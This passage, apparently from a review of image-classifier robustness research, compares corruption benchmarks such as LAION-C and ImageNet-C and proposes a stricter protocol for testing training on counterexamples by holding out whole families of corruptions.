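One of LAION-C's distortions turns a picture into a mosaic of other photographs, which no ordinary camera does. A poor score on LAION-C may therefore be irrelevant to a developer whose cameras produce mainly blur and noise, and improving that score could take effort away from problems that do occur. Li and colleagues reply that an artificial distortion can stand in for the unexpected ones that arise in use. This reasonably supports using LAION-C to test a claim about new distortions in general, but someone choosing a classifier for a bus camera would learn more from photographs with rain, glare and dirt on the lens.

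The follow-up by Laugros and colleagues provides some evidence on what makes an artificial test useful in practice. They measured how closely robustness on artificial benchmarks correlated with robustness on five sets of naturally varied pictures, including sketches, renditions and objects seen from unusual angles. Benchmarks with six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from two of their six corruption groups, and 0.72 when they came from all six. With three corruptions from each group, the correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C.

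Covering more kinds of change therefore seems to help, even when none of them is unusual. The advantage over ImageNet-C is modest and inconsistent. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals, ImageNet-C was the better predictor, at 0.86 compared with 0.79.

### A test for classifiers trained on counterexamples

These studies suggest a stricter test of counterexample training, which starts by grouping corruptions into families by how much they overlap and keeping whole families out of training. For example, if the search for failures on the school bus is allowed to use blurs and lighting changes, researchers could tune the method on colour distortions and keep spatial changes and obstructions for the final test. They should not count noise as a new type, because it overlaps with blur. If lighting and colour also overlap, they should tune on another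 family.

Once the search has finished, the researchers should measure how close its pictures come to each test corruption. Checking the list of operations beforehand is not enough, because a search can combine permitted operations into something that looks like a forbidden one. The minimal sample distance suits this purpose because it can detect a few close examples in a large training set. But it missed the resemblance between blue noise and impulse noise, so the overlapping score is a useful second check. The researchers should report their results alongside these measurements, so readers can see whether accuracy falls as the test corruptions become less like the training pictures.

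A score on a held-out corruption is easier to interpret next to the scores of two reference networks, one with standard training and one trained directly on that corruption. If these score 40% and 70%, and the network trained on counterexamples scores 52%, training on counterexamples has closed 40% of the gap. A third reference network, trained on random combinations of the same components with the same amount of computation, would show how much of that gain came from searching for counterexamples.

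Combinations need results of their own, because an average over all the tests can hide a failure on one kind:

| What is new | Example after training on blur and darkening |
|---|---|
| Combination of known components | Motion blur, then darkening, if training included each but never the two together |
| Type | A square covering part of the picture |
| Combination with a new type | Darkening, then a covering square |

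None of the test corruptions should influence the method. This rules out using them to set the strength of the distortions, as Rusak and colleagues did with their Gaussian noise. It also rules out using them to decide when to stop the search or which network to report. Mintun and colleagues recommend separate validation and test sets of corruptions, just as researchers already keep separate sets of pictures. They warn that the extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for validation are too similar to its main ones for this.

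Pretraining counts as training, so a researcher who starts from a web-trained network cannot hold out blur, even if the later counterexamples contain none. The cleanest experiment starts from an untrained network and a smaller set of pictures whose contents are known. Work at that scale takes little compute. Mintun and colleagues needed about an hour on one graphics processor to collect the signals for an augmentation method on CIFAR-10, and Laugros and colleagues calculated all their overlapping scores for ImageNet-C in two weeks on one processor.
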